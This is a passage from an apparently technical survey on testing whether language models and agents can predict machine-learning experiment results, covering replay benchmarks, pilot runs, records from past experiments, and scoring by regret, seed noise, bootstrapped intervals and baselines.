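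Of the five models given this extra freedom, only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget. Claude Opus 4.6 spent more and more as it went along and ended with a lower score. The agent could still spend the budget on two full runs, so the extra freedom shouldn't have hurt a system with good judgment.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the models lacked the judgment to plan experiments and interpret the results. That fits the SLDBench v2 results, but five tasks are a small sample. The score also depends on the method the agent invents, so a bad result may come from a weak idea rather than poorly chosen experiments. However, the agents could test any of their ideas at any of the four sizes, which is impossible with a catalogue of past runs.

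### Experiments that nobody ran

Replay can return a result only for an experiment that somebody has already run. If an agent suspects that configuration B is behind because of a bad learning rate, it can't check unless the catalogue of past runs includes B at another learning rate. Replay therefore can't reward an agent for thinking of an informative experiment that nobody has run, or penalize one for failing to. The catalogue also gives the agent a hint, because it shows which variables earlier researchers thought were worth changing.

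Guo and colleagues let the agent propose any configuration. If the proposal isn't in their table, the program substitutes the entry with the most similar text. This works well for correcting typing errors, but it would be a poor way to judge a new idea because the agent would receive the result of a different experiment.

Earlier researchers' choices can also make a bad selection strategy look good. Yang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Model Research in AgentX*, replayed 473 experiments on industrial recommendation models. The system selected up to 20 experiments, some of which became available only after it had selected the ones they built on. On the four main sets of experiments, random selection found results about as good as agents did when they inspected the code first. All 60 replays reached the target improvement, 46 of them with the first experiment selected. People and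 agents had already filtered the ideas, often extending the most promising ones, so a random pick from the record was likely to be good. A random pick from everything a researcher might try would presumably do much worse.

Recorded prices can also mislead by overstating the cost of following a single run over time. In SLDBench v2, the price of a checkpoint may include all the training up to that point. An agent that buys two checkpoints from the same run would then pay twice for the training they share, which a developer would pay for only once.

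A partial remedy is to fit a model to the recorded runs and use it to estimate the results of experiments that nobody ran. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) does this with more than 1,000 training runs of language models with up to 1 billion parameters. An agent could request an estimate for any combination of settings within the range covered. Producing 100 estimates takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, whereas the training itself would take about 3,500 GPU-hours. *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* (2020) found that such a model can even predict repeat runs better than a lookup table of recorded results. When trained on one run each of more than about 21,500 network designs, the model did better than the table because it averaged out some of the noise.

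ScAn-Bench compares methods for collecting data, with a target at 20 times the compute of the largest experiment available. A search method that concentrated on promising configurations found low losses early, but it predicted the best model size poorly because its data was too narrow. Methods that covered a range of sizes in a fixed pattern predicted it well. This agrees with what Meng and colleagues found about spreading out experiments.

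However, the fitted model's typical error in loss was 0.27 on held-out language-model runs, although it ranked configurations well (a rank correlation of 0.95). The final gap between configurations A and B is only 0.06, so an agent could lose a close comparison because of the fitted model's error. The fitted model is also least reliable for unusual configurations, which are the ones replay can't test.

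Live training has neither problem, but its cost limits it to small models. Zhao and colleagues propose testing how agents manage a sweep by using replay for cheap, repeatable comparisons and live runs when an agent tries something new. They would also count how many eventual winners an agent stopped by mistake.

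## Predicting results from a description and from earlier experiments

An agent with limited compute has to guess which experiments are worth running. If it can predict that a change will hurt, it can use the compute for something else. Several groups have tested how well language models predict the effect of a change from a description alone, before the run starts. Some recent tests also give the model records of earlier experiments, which a laboratory would have.

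### Pairs of published ideas

Conference papers usually compare a new method with older ones, so they supply many questions with known answers. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) turns such comparisons into 1,585 test questions. Each question gives a research goal, such as finding prompts that make a chatbot ignore its safety rules, and describes two methods without their results. The system must predict which method won on more of the benchmarks in the original conference paper. At least one method in each pair appeared after 1 June 2024, the training data cutoff for GPT-4.1, the main model tested.

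GPT-4.1 got about 52% right, even when it could search for related earlier papers, and other models of the time did little better. After Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, it reached 77%. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45% to 54%, so the descriptions presumably don't contain a giveaway that any model could learn.

The scores near 50% may understate how well the untrained models could predict results. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the order of the methods swapped, and counted the answer as wrong unless the model picked the same method both times. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses the same rule and puts random guessing at 25%. A model that answered consistently on 80% of the pairs, and was right on 65% of those, would score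 52%.

Human experts also found the task hard. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers and gave them 45 pairs on language-processing topics they knew well. The majority vote of five researchers was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). The best researcher on each topic, chosen after the fact, would have got 27 right, only two fewer than the system.

Researchers seldom publish a paper about a method that lost to its baselines, so a system could do well on published comparisons by recognizing which method the paper was proposing and predicting that it won. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer method had won, which is some evidence that their system was not doing this. They also tested the system on 33 unpublished ideas for prompting language models. It correctly predicted whether an idea would beat its baseline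 for 21 of the 33 (64%). That is lower than its 77% accuracy on published comparisons, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 78%.

Mule and colleagues built 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards and asked models which method in each pair scored higher on a particular benchmark. Fine-tuning raised the score of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 20% to 77.1%. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without such training.

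Some of this skill may come from knowledge of particular leaderboards. The training and test sets contained different methods but drew on the same leaderboards and years, so the fine-tuned model could learn what kind of method tends to win on each. This resembles the leakage from sibling runs. Mule and colleagues also tested the models on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. On these harder pairs, GPT-5 and the fine-tuned model both fell to 46%, so the fine-tuned model no longer had an advantage.

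Some of the skill carried over to Wen and colleagues' questions. A version of Qwen3-8B that Mule and colleagues trained to reason before answering got 67.5% of them right. However, its written reasoning was a poor guide to how it decided. The justification for a choice was often that one idea was more recent, even when the descriptions included no dates.

### Candidate programs and pilot runs

Research agents write many programs that perform badly, and their logs include these failures, which papers leave out. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 895 programs that two agents had written for 26 MLE-bench competitions, and formed 18,438 pairs within competitions. Pairing within a competition matters because *MLE-World* (2026) found that statistics about the task alone predict many programs' scores.

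The language model reads two programs and a short report on the data, then predicts which program will score higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50.8% for always choosing the more complex program. On a smaller set of pairs, removing the report lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 61.3% to 56.7%, and replacing it with a report about unrelated data was no better than removing it.

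An accuracy of 61.5% looks more useful given that even running both programs does not always identify the better one. A program normally measures its own performance on data it has set aside. Zheng and colleagues found that the program with the better result on this data also did better on the hidden test only 72.2% of the time. Predicting without a run therefore improved on guessing by about half as much as running both programs did. Choosing from a longer list was harder, and when given five programs, the model put the best one first 31% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess.

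In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) measured how much a few small runs add to such a judgment. Their research agent repeatedly takes a promising program and writes modified versions of it. They took 1,000 pairs of versions from past runs, each pair sharing a parent program, and asked which version would eventually lead to the better test score after further modifications. The correct answers somewhat favour versions that scored well immediately, because the agent then spent more effort improving them.

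The model had access to earlier programs from the same search and their scores. The table shows how its accuracy changed when it could also run pilot experiments on one H200 chip.

| Model | Time for pilot runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 67.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5 minutes | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 | 30 minutes | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 | 4 hours | 84.0% |

Five minutes of pilot runs added almost 14 points to GPT-5's accuracy, and nearly four more hours added less than 6. An examiner who allows any pilot runs should also report the accuracy without them, because accuracy with pilot runs is a poor measure of how well the system predicts from a description.

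These pilots are proxy runs and have the usual weaknesses. Pilots that used all the data predicted the winner better than those that used a sample. Predictions were less accurate when the model saved time by removing the learning-rate schedule or simplifying the data augmentation (the altered copies of training examples that a program generates), because the full programs often depended on these. Removing other parts, such as the averaging of several models, did not reduce accuracy.

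Better choices also improved the agent's final results. Foster and colleagues had an agent write 15 candidates at each step on 20 research tasks and run only one. When the choice was random, the agent's average score after 24 hours was 0.684. The score rose to 0.711 when a language model chose from the descriptions and code, and to 0.729 when the choice used five-minute pilot runs. An agent that could run all 15 without using extra time and keep the best would have reached 0.748. The experiment used Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, for both writing and choosing.

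### Predicting the size of an effect

A developer comparing changes that require different amounts of resources needs to know how much each would help. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* tested whether five models could predict the score a program would reach after a described change. Three of the models had generated the 288 changes for eight small MLE-bench competitions. Half were meant to raise the score, and the rest to look reasonable but lower it.

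Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction correctly for 82% of the changes and GPT-6 Astra for 76%. Claude Opus 5.5 also had the highest R², at 0.49, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 0.41 and GPT-6 Astra at 0.38. R² here is the squared correlation between predicted and actual changes, so unlike the R² used for scaling laws, it doesn't penalize predictions that are consistently too small. Each change was run only once, so some of the unexplained variation is noise. The results are still much better than the near-chance figures from 2025, although the tasks differ.

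The models could be badly wrong about individual changes. GPT-6 Astra proposed increasing a penalty on large weights tenfold in a program that identifies dog breeds, and expected the program to get worse. Claude Opus 5.5 also predicted a drop, of 1.3 standard deviations of the changes seen on that task, but the program improved by 1.0 standard deviation.

All five models' predictions were somewhat too large, judged by the slope of actual changes against predicted ones. A developer has the prediction and wants to know the result, so this slope is more useful than the reverse. When Claude Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 1 standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged only about 0.8. The paper instead concludes that all five models underestimate large changes, because the predicted change rose by less than the actual one. For Claude Opus 5.5, the slope of predicted against actual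 changes was 0.61, so an actual change of 2 standard deviations corresponded to a prediction of about 1.2. But a forecaster who is unsure should predict less than the extreme results that sometimes occur. If the predictions were well calibrated, this slope would equal R², which was 0.49 here, and dividing 0.49 by 0.61 gives the figure of 0.8 above.

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict scores, but showed them earlier experiments from the same project. They used 1,173 experiments from four TasteVal tasks and divided each prediction error by how much scores in that project usually changed from one experiment to the next. Predicting that each score would match the previous one gave an average error of 0.61. Scores vary randomly between repeated runs, so the average error can't go below about 0.21. The best models closed about half of the gap between those two figures.

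### Records from the same and from other environments

The test closest to a laboratory's situation is in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), by Wang, Liu and colleagues. They assembled 2,653 records of experiments from nine research environments. The experiments used about 172,000 H100-hours. Each environment consists of a reference model and its data, training code, compute budget and evaluation. Five of the environments pretrain ordinary language models, and a sixth pretrains a diffusion model, which generates text by filling in many positions at once. The other three cover mathematics training, reinforcement learning on programming problems, and the speed of a finished model.

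Each experiment changes something in the reference, such as the optimizer, the architecture or the learning-rate schedule. The outcome is the gain, which is how much better the changed version scores than the reference. In the five ordinary pretraining environments, the score is the loss, in bits per byte of text, on the correct answers to ten sets of benchmark questions. The language model reads the environment's description and the exact change, then predicts the median gain, which is also the prediction target in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026).

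Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 either no records, records of other changes in the same environment, or records from other environments only. For the last condition, they used each of the five ordinary pretraining environments in turn as the target. The model got 244 records from the other four and predicted the gains of 71 changes in the target. The researchers removed these changes and their close variants from the records. As a baseline, they used a nearest-neighbour rule that predicts the median gain of the most similar changes in the records.

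The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual gains.

| Target environment | Source of the records | Claude Opus 5 without records | Claude Opus 5 with records | Nearest-neighbour rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-100M | Same environment | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Diffusion | Same environment | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Same environment | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Programming | Same environment | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
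| Inference speed | Same environment | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| OLMo3-100M | Other environments | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| OLMo3-190M | Other environments | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 | Other environments | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Marin | Other environments | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Nanochat | Other environments | 0.57 | 0.71 | −0.17 |

Records from the same environment raised the average from 0.51 to 0.77, and records from other environments raised it from 0.63 to 0.73. The starting averages differ because the two comparisons used different test changes. The second improvement is less certain because the 95% intervals for the increase include zero on OLMo3-190M and Marin.

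### Choosing three of sixteen

Wang and colleagues also tested whether better predictions lead to better choices. They randomly divided the test changes into groups of 16 and had each method pick three to run. They measured regret as the gap between the best gain in the group and the best gain among the three picks.

| Method, in the five pretraining environments | Average regret (bits per byte) |
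|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.0111 |
| Nearest-neighbour rule, records from other environments | 0.0046 |
| Claude Opus 5 without records | 0.0025 |
| Claude Opus 5, records from other environments | 0.0012 |

The records cut Claude Opus 5's regret by 52%. Records from the same environment cut it by an average of 58% across the five environments in that test. But in pretraining, the regret was very small even without records. It was less than the standard deviation of the scores, which was 0.003 to 0.006 bits per byte when Wang and colleagues repeated the reference runs with three seeds. A developer would notice the improvement over a random choice, but the further improvement of 0.0013 bits per byte from the records would be hard to see in any single run.

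The effect was easier to see in reinforcement learning on programming problems. Regret there was 4.2 percentage points with a random choice, 2.2 with Claude Opus 5 alone and 0.8 with Claude Opus 5 and records. On inference speed, the nearest-neighbour rule chose better than Claude Opus 5 did with the same records, although the rule's overall ranking was worse.

In a longer simulation on OLMo3-100M, 16 new candidates arrived in each of eight rounds, and each method ran three per round. Records from the same environment raised the best gain found by 15.8%, compared with 11.6% for records from other environments. Scoring 16 candidates by prediction cost about $6, while a typical experiment cost $127.

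### Why records mattered more than the model

Wang and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo3-100M with 13 language models. Their rank correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with records from the same environment, so the weakest model with records slightly outperformed the strongest without them. More reasoning helped much less. Raising Claude Opus 5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89.

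This is probably because much of what determines the result is specific to the environment. We can expect from general knowledge that a higher learning rate might speed up training, but we can't work out by more reasoning whether this reference model's rate is already too high. One earlier experiment could show that. Zhao and colleagues found something similar when forecasting loss curves, where related runs reduced the error substantially but tools and extra steps mostly didn't.

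However, the nearest-neighbour rule, which uses no knowledge of training, scored 0.78 on the same changes. The weakest language model had the same records and scored only 0.64. Much of the improvement therefore comes from having the results of similar changes, and a system has to score above 0.78, as Claude Opus 5 did with 0.90, before its use of the records is evidence of judgment.

The 320 records supplied for this test also took a lot of compute to produce, about 5,700 H100-hours at the environment's average per experiment. A laboratory has such records anyway, but a system that enters a new environment has to rely on records from other environments. On OLMo3-100M, records from other environments raised Claude Opus 5's correlation by 0.14, half as much as local records did, though the two gains were measured on different sets of changes.

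### When similar experiments mislead

Records from other environments need interpretation, as one change to the optimizer in Nanochat, a variant of Muon from the nanoGPT speedrun, shows. Most of the similar changes in the other environments had helped, so the nearest-neighbour rule predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. The change made the result worse by 0.036 bits per byte. Claude Opus 5, without any records, predicted that it would be worse by 0.035.

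Nanochat's reference model already used Muon, so a new Muon variant could improve on it only by beating the existing version. Where the reference uses a weaker optimizer, switching to Muon brings its full advantage. Descriptions of the two changes look alike even though the baselines differ. This was apparently not an isolated case, since the rule's correlation on Nanochat was slightly negative.

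Cases like this help a test separate a system that reads the reference recipe from one that matches descriptions. An examiner can look for them by listing changes that helped in most environments and hurt in one. A system can make the same mistake across scales, for example if a change makes up for a weakness that only small models have.

### Adding a second scale

None of these tests involves a scaling decision, because the outcome is always measured at the scale given in the question. The models in the five ordinary pretraining environments have only 100 to 190 million parameters. The programming environment uses a 7-billion-parameter model, but its changes are also judged at that size.

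The two OLMo3 environments come close to a test across scales, because they share their code and the records supplied for one include records from the other. But the researchers removed the tested changes from these records, so Claude Opus 5 never saw what a change did at 100 million parameters before predicting its effect at 190 million. Even if it had, the test would have covered less than a twofold difference in size.

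The record format would need only a few additions to cover a second scale.

| Part of the record | What it holds now | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Reference recipe and its score, data, compute budget, evaluation | A larger reference run, and the rule for adjusting settings such as the learning rate to its size |
| Change | Code or settings that differ from the reference | How the change itself adjusts to size |
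| Outcome | Gain over the reference | Gain over the larger reference |
| Other details | Seed, and whether the run finished | Seeds at both scales, and the date of each result |

In the made-up example, if configuration A is the reference and configuration B is the change, the record would show a gain of −0.050 nats at C = 1 and +0.062 nats at C = 1,000. The system would get complete records for earlier changes. For a new change, it would get only the description and the small-scale gain, and would predict the gain at the larger scale. As in the ranking tasks, the examiner could repeat the question without the small-scale gain or without the earlier records.

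One obvious baseline predicts that the gain at large scale will equal the gain at small scale. A second fits a line to the earlier records and uses it to predict the large-scale gain from the small-scale gain. This line accounts for how much gains usually shrink with scale, as the advantage of new optimizers over AdamW did. A system has to beat the second baseline to show that it can predict which changes lose more of their gain than others.

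The larger runs would use most of the compute. An average OLMo3-100M experiment took about 18 H100-hours. Tripling the model size with the same number of tokens per parameter takes nine times the compute, so 71 changes would need about 11,000 H100-hours. At ten times the size, they would need about 127,000, almost three quarters of what the whole collection used. DataDecide could provide a first version without new training. One of its 25 recipes would serve as the reference and the other 24 as changes, though these would all be changes to the data.

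The larger runs should include some changes that lost at small scale, ideally a random sample. Laboratories mostly scale up what worked, so their existing records would contain hardly any changes like configuration B.

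## Scoring: baselines, noise and the number of independent cases

Suppose a system ranks DataDecide's 25 recipes and gets 84% of the 300 pairs right, while copying the ranking at 150 million parameters gets 80%. The extra four points may not help a developer choose a recipe, and the system could have gained them by placing just one recipe more accurately. The examiner therefore has to decide what to count before the test, then estimate how much of the result could be luck.

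### Matching the measure to the decision

Suppose recipes A, B, C and D reach 60, 55, 54.9 and 54.8% accuracy at the target scale. Regret is the best available result minus the result of the option the system ranked first.

| Predicted order | Pairs right | Rank correlation (Spearman) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | 5 of 6 | 0.8 | 5 points |
| A, B, D, C | 5 of 6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A, D, C, B | 3 of 6 | 0.2 | 0 |

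The first two orders have the same decision accuracy and rank correlation, but a developer who followed the first would train B and lose 5 points. The third order gets no more pairs right than guessing does on average, yet a developer who followed it would lose no points.

Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they replayed the four DCLM sweeps. Given only the beginnings of the loss curves, GPT-5.6 Sol ordered 91% of the clearly different pairs correctly, but continuing only its first choice gave a regret of 17.8% of the range between the best and worst runs. When it also had the settings and descriptions, it ordered 90% of the pairs correctly, but its first choice was the best run in all four sweeps.

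The right measure depends on what the developer will do with the answer.

| Decision | Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one configuration for the target run | Regret | How well the system judged the other options |
| Settle many separate two-way choices | Decision accuracy | The cost of each mistake |
| Put a long list of candidates in order | Rank correlation | Whether the mistakes are at the top |
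| Decide whether a run is worth its cost | Average error, in nats or points | Whether the errors change the order |
| Decide whether to buy more evidence first | Brier score | How much a wrong choice would cost |
| Plan for good and bad outcomes | Quantile loss | Whether errors are shared between options |

Regret in points or nats is easy to interpret but hard to average over sweeps that use different units. Dividing it by the range of results removes the units but makes the score depend on the worst option. In the example, choosing B gives a regret of 96% of the range. Adding a fifth recipe that reaches only 40% would reduce the regret for the same choice to 25% of the range. A ranking of 25 recipes yields only one regret, so the examiner may want to average over many random groups of, say, five recipes.

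The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the probability the system gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Quantile loss is the penalty used in the Delphi question, where the system gave five percentiles of its forecast.

Well-calibrated probabilities can still lead to poor choices. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts to calculate which run in each of 33 sweeps was most likely to finish best. These favourites had an average probability of 42% and won 15 sweeps (45%), so the probabilities were about right. But choosing the run that was leading at the cutoff would have picked the winner in 23 sweeps.

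Forecast error is also a weak guide to regret. Across the language models that Zhao and colleagues tested, the skill score had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with lower regret when one run per sweep continued. Their simulation shows that regret also depends on how errors vary between runs. When errors were independent, forecasts had to remove 95% of the error of repeating the last value before it was safe to continue only one run per Marin sweep. When forecasts removed the same proportion of the error on every run, 60% was enough.

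Which system wins can depend on the measure, so the examiner should choose the measure before seeing any answers. Zhao and colleagues ranked up to 26 forecasting methods under several measures. Mean absolute error and root mean squared error gave almost the same ranking (Kendall's τ averaged 0.97), but mean absolute error and quantile loss agreed much less (0.68). Relative error was unstable on some fine-tuning runs because their losses ended near zero.

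### How noise limits a perfect forecaster

The answer key consists of measured results, which include seed noise. Suppose recipe A is truly 1 point better than recipe B, results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the examiner has three seeds of each. The measured difference then has a standard error of

1.5 × √(2/3) = 1.22 points.

The true gap is 0.82 standard errors, so A comes out ahead about 79% of the time if the noise is normally distributed. With one seed per recipe, the standard error is 2.12 points and A comes out ahead only 68% of the time. Reaching 95% would take about a dozen seeds per recipe.

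A forecaster who always knows which recipe is truly better would therefore score 79% on such pairs. Noise also shrinks the measured differences between systems. A system that identifies the better recipe 90% of the time would score 73%, and one that does so 80% of the time would score 68%, so a real difference of 10 points appears as about 6.

A system gets a better Brier score if it allows for this noise. The best answer here is 79%, which has an expected score of 0.164, compared with 0.207 for answering 100%. Noise affects regret less than accuracy, because it mostly reverses pairs that are close. A system that always picks A would have an average measured regret of only 0.14 points.

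Numerical forecasts have a similar limit. If the target is a single run with the same noise, even a perfect forecast of the mean score will be off by 1.2 points on average. *Signal and Noise* found that forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter model's results tended to be worse on benchmarks where its score fluctuated more between late checkpoints (a correlation of 0.65 across 30 benchmarks). If a forecast's error is smaller than these fluctuations, part of its accuracy is luck.

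### Measuring the noise

Ideally, the estimate of noise comes from repeated runs in the same suite. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested 16 combinations of design choices in small language models. It first estimated the noise from one run of each combination by assuming that most of the choices had no effect, which gave an uncertainty of 0.0102 nats per effect. Repeated runs then showed a seed noise of 0.0036 nats, which implies an uncertainty of about 0.0018 nats for the same effects. An examiner who relied on the first figure would have thrown out many usable comparisons.

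Fixing only one source of randomness doesn't reduce the noise much. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the initialization and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initialization varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Each figure comes from five runs, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

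Large training runs are seldom repeated, but the variation between a run's last checkpoints can give a rough idea of the noise. *Signal and Noise* trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, half with different initializations and half with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between these runs also varied more between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for initialization and 0.86 for data order). The last checkpoints can therefore show which benchmarks are noisier, but the two kinds of variation may differ in size, so a few repeated runs are still useful.

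Averaging scores over each model's last few checkpoints makes the measured ranking of the large models a little more reliable. In *Signal and Noise*, doing this at both the small and large scales raised the decision accuracy of 60-million-parameter models from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of 30 benchmarks. Replacing accuracy with the loss on the correct answer, in bits per byte, helped more. It raised the decision accuracy of 150-million-parameter models from 77.0% to 83.7% on the same average, and from 46.0% to 76.7% on GSM8K.

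But changing the measure at the target scale changes which recipe counts as the winner. Magnusson and colleagues found that two mathematics benchmarks became more than 80% predictable only when the probability of the correct answer replaced accuracy as the measure at the target scale. They leave open whether the change is justified. It seems reasonable if the developer cares about that probability, but not if they will judge the finished model by how many problems it solves.

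### Near-ties

Some pairs finish so close that their recorded winner is almost arbitrary. The simplest remedy is to leave out pairs whose recorded gap is below a set minimum. With the noise in the example and three seeds, the recorded winner of a pair with a 2-point gap would be the better recipe about 95% of the time if gaps of all sizes were equally common. Small gaps are probably more common than large ones, so the real figure would be somewhat lower.

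Zhao and colleagues used a minimum gap of 0.006 nats in their controlled sweep and found that their results also held at 0, 0.003 and 0.012. This check is useful because a result that depends on one particular threshold is weak evidence. Removing close pairs makes the test easier for all methods, so the examiner also has to recalculate every baseline on the remaining pairs.

A small gap between a few noisy runs doesn't show that two options are equal, so a small recorded gap isn't enough to mark the system's answer of "no real difference" correct. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) recommend fixing a margin in advance and declaring two methods equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies within it.

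Showing equivalence takes many more runs than most suites have. Knopov and Shvai compared two training methods with two runs each. The methods' scores were within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, and the equivalence margin was 0.01. The comparison had only about a 3% chance of showing equivalence, and an 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method even if the methods were exactly equal. In the example with three seeds, the 90% interval would typically extend about 2.6 points in each direction, so it would be unlikely to fit within a margin of 1 point.

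It is usually better to ask for a probability and leave ties out of the answer key. Scoring by regret requires no threshold for ties, because picking the worse configuration in a near-tie adds almost no regret.

### Why 300 pairs are not 300 cases

Each of DataDecide's recipes appears in 24 pairs. If copying the small-scale order puts one recipe 12 places too low, a system that moves it to the right place gets 12 more pairs right. Placing that one recipe correctly accounts for the whole improvement from 80% to 84%.

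This dependence widens the score's confidence interval. Each pair shares a recipe with 46 others. If r is the average correlation between the results of two pairs that share a recipe, the variance of the score is 1 + 46r times what it would be if the pairs were independent.

| Correlation between pairs that share a recipe | 95% interval around 84% |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent pairs) | 80% to 88% |
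| 0.05 | 76% to 92% |
| 0.1 | 74% to 94% |
| 0.2 | 71% to 97% |

The examiner can estimate an interval for the score without knowing r by bootstrapping over recipes. To do this, the examiner draws 25 recipes at random, with replacement, and recalculates the score on all pairs of different recipes in the draw. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval. Asking about ten benchmarks instead of one produces 3,000 questions, but there are still only 25 recipes to draw from.

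Even 25 may overstate the number of independent cases, because many of the recipes are variants of the same few collections. A system that misjudges one variant will probably misjudge the related ones, so the examiner should also try resampling whole families of recipes, which leaves about nine units. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using normal-approximation error bars with fewer than a few hundred data points. A bootstrap with so few units also tends to give intervals that are too narrow.

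The same problem occurs in ordinary benchmarks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates standard errors for DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 when they were grouped by passage. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate grouped standard errors, but pairs of recipes need the bootstrap above because each pair belongs to two groups, one for each recipe.

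For other tasks, the natural unit to count is the sweep or the source. GPT-5.6 Sol ordered all 36 main pairs correctly in Zhao and colleagues' second controlled sweep, where the described change sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. If the pairs were independent, random guessing would have about a 1 in 69 billion chance of doing this. But the pairs come from six seeds, and Zhao and colleagues counted each seed as one case. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the simple rules on all six, which gives a p-value of 0.031. This is decent evidence, but far weaker than 36 independent pairs would provide.

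The 30 tasks that Meng and colleagues use come from only 14 sources. To measure how much worse agents predict when they have to buy their data, the researchers took the median within each source, then the median across sources, and resampled whole sources to get intervals. The squared error grew by a factor of 1.5 to 4.7, depending on the agent system, and all eight intervals were above 1. The increase in error is therefore fairly secure, but the differences between systems with similar scores are not.

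When comparing a system with a baseline, the examiner should calculate the difference between their scores on the same questions, as Miller recommends, and bootstrap that difference. The system and the baseline tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the variation cancels. If their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with separate sets of questions.

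Asking a system the same question several times reduces the effect of randomness in its answers. In an example from Miller, four answers per question halve the total variance, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Reducing the variance further requires more questions, which for ranking tasks means more recipes.

### Baselines for every test

Whether a score of 84% is impressive depends on how well simpler methods, or baselines, do on the same questions. Beating each baseline rules out a different explanation for a good score.

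| Baseline | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|
| Copying the small-scale order | The system can anticipate some rank reversals |
| A scaling law fitted to the same small runs | It does more than extend a trend |
| A regressor trained on past runs | It does more than match patterns in similar runs |
| The same model without the small-scale results | It uses the experiments as well as what it already knew |
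| Human experts under equal conditions | It could improve on a laboratory's existing judgment |

The first baseline should rank configurations by the best small-scale measure available, which for very small models is often not accuracy. The regressor can also be a strong baseline. On Zhao and colleagues' 129 newer runs, a set of decision trees trained on past runs had a skill of 0.76, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both had 0.74. Without that comparison, 0.74 would look like good evidence of expertise. As the NCPL results showed, the regressor's training data must exclude runs from the test sweeps.

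Removing information from the model's prompt shows what the score depends on. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the best of several values for one setting, it was right 61% of the time with records of past sweeps and 46% of the time when it saw only the configurations. Guessing at random would have been right 39% of the time, so most of the improvement over chance came from the records.

Another useful baseline is a rule that exploits the design of the test. In Zhao and colleagues' first controlled sweep, where freezing the embeddings always did harm, continuing the current leader gave a regret of 0.060 nats. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts reduced this to 0.027, but a rule that excluded every run described as having frozen embeddings and then continued the leader among the rest reduced it to 0.015.

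Language models sometimes give unusable answers, while baselines answer every question. In TEA LEAVES, Claude Opus 5 gave readable numbers for 1,181 of 1,200 forecasting requests, but only 822 answers followed the required format exactly. Accepting any answer with readable numbers is fairer, since the test isn't about formatting. When an answer has no readable numbers, the examiner can substitute the simplest baseline's answer, so that a system can't raise its score by skipping hard questions.

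### The missing human scores

Human baselines are scarce. Zhao and colleagues compare five families of forecasters, none of them human, and Meng and colleagues compare agents with a fitted law and fixed purchase rules. Wen, Si and colleagues tested 25 researchers, but on 45 pairs of published ideas with no change of scale. Even if the pairs are independent, a score on 45 of them has a 95% interval of about ±15 percentage points. There seems to be no published human score for ranking a suite like DataDecide at a larger scale.

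Without a human baseline, we can't tell from a score of 84% whether a system judges training configurations better than the researchers who now choose them. Given the same files, those researchers might score 90%, or they might do no better than assuming the small-scale ranking holds at large scale.

Under equal conditions, the experts get the same descriptions and small-scale results as the system, may run code, and can't look up the outcome. They need enough time to do the task properly, and the examiner should report how long they took and what the system's answers cost. The examiner also has to decide in advance whether to compare the system with a typical expert or with a group's combined answer, because picking the best expert afterwards rewards luck.

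Pretraining experts may already know the DataDecide results, and a language model may have been trained on them, so the fairest way to compare the two is to record both sets of predictions before a new sweep finishes.

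## What a score on small runs says about decisions at frontier scale

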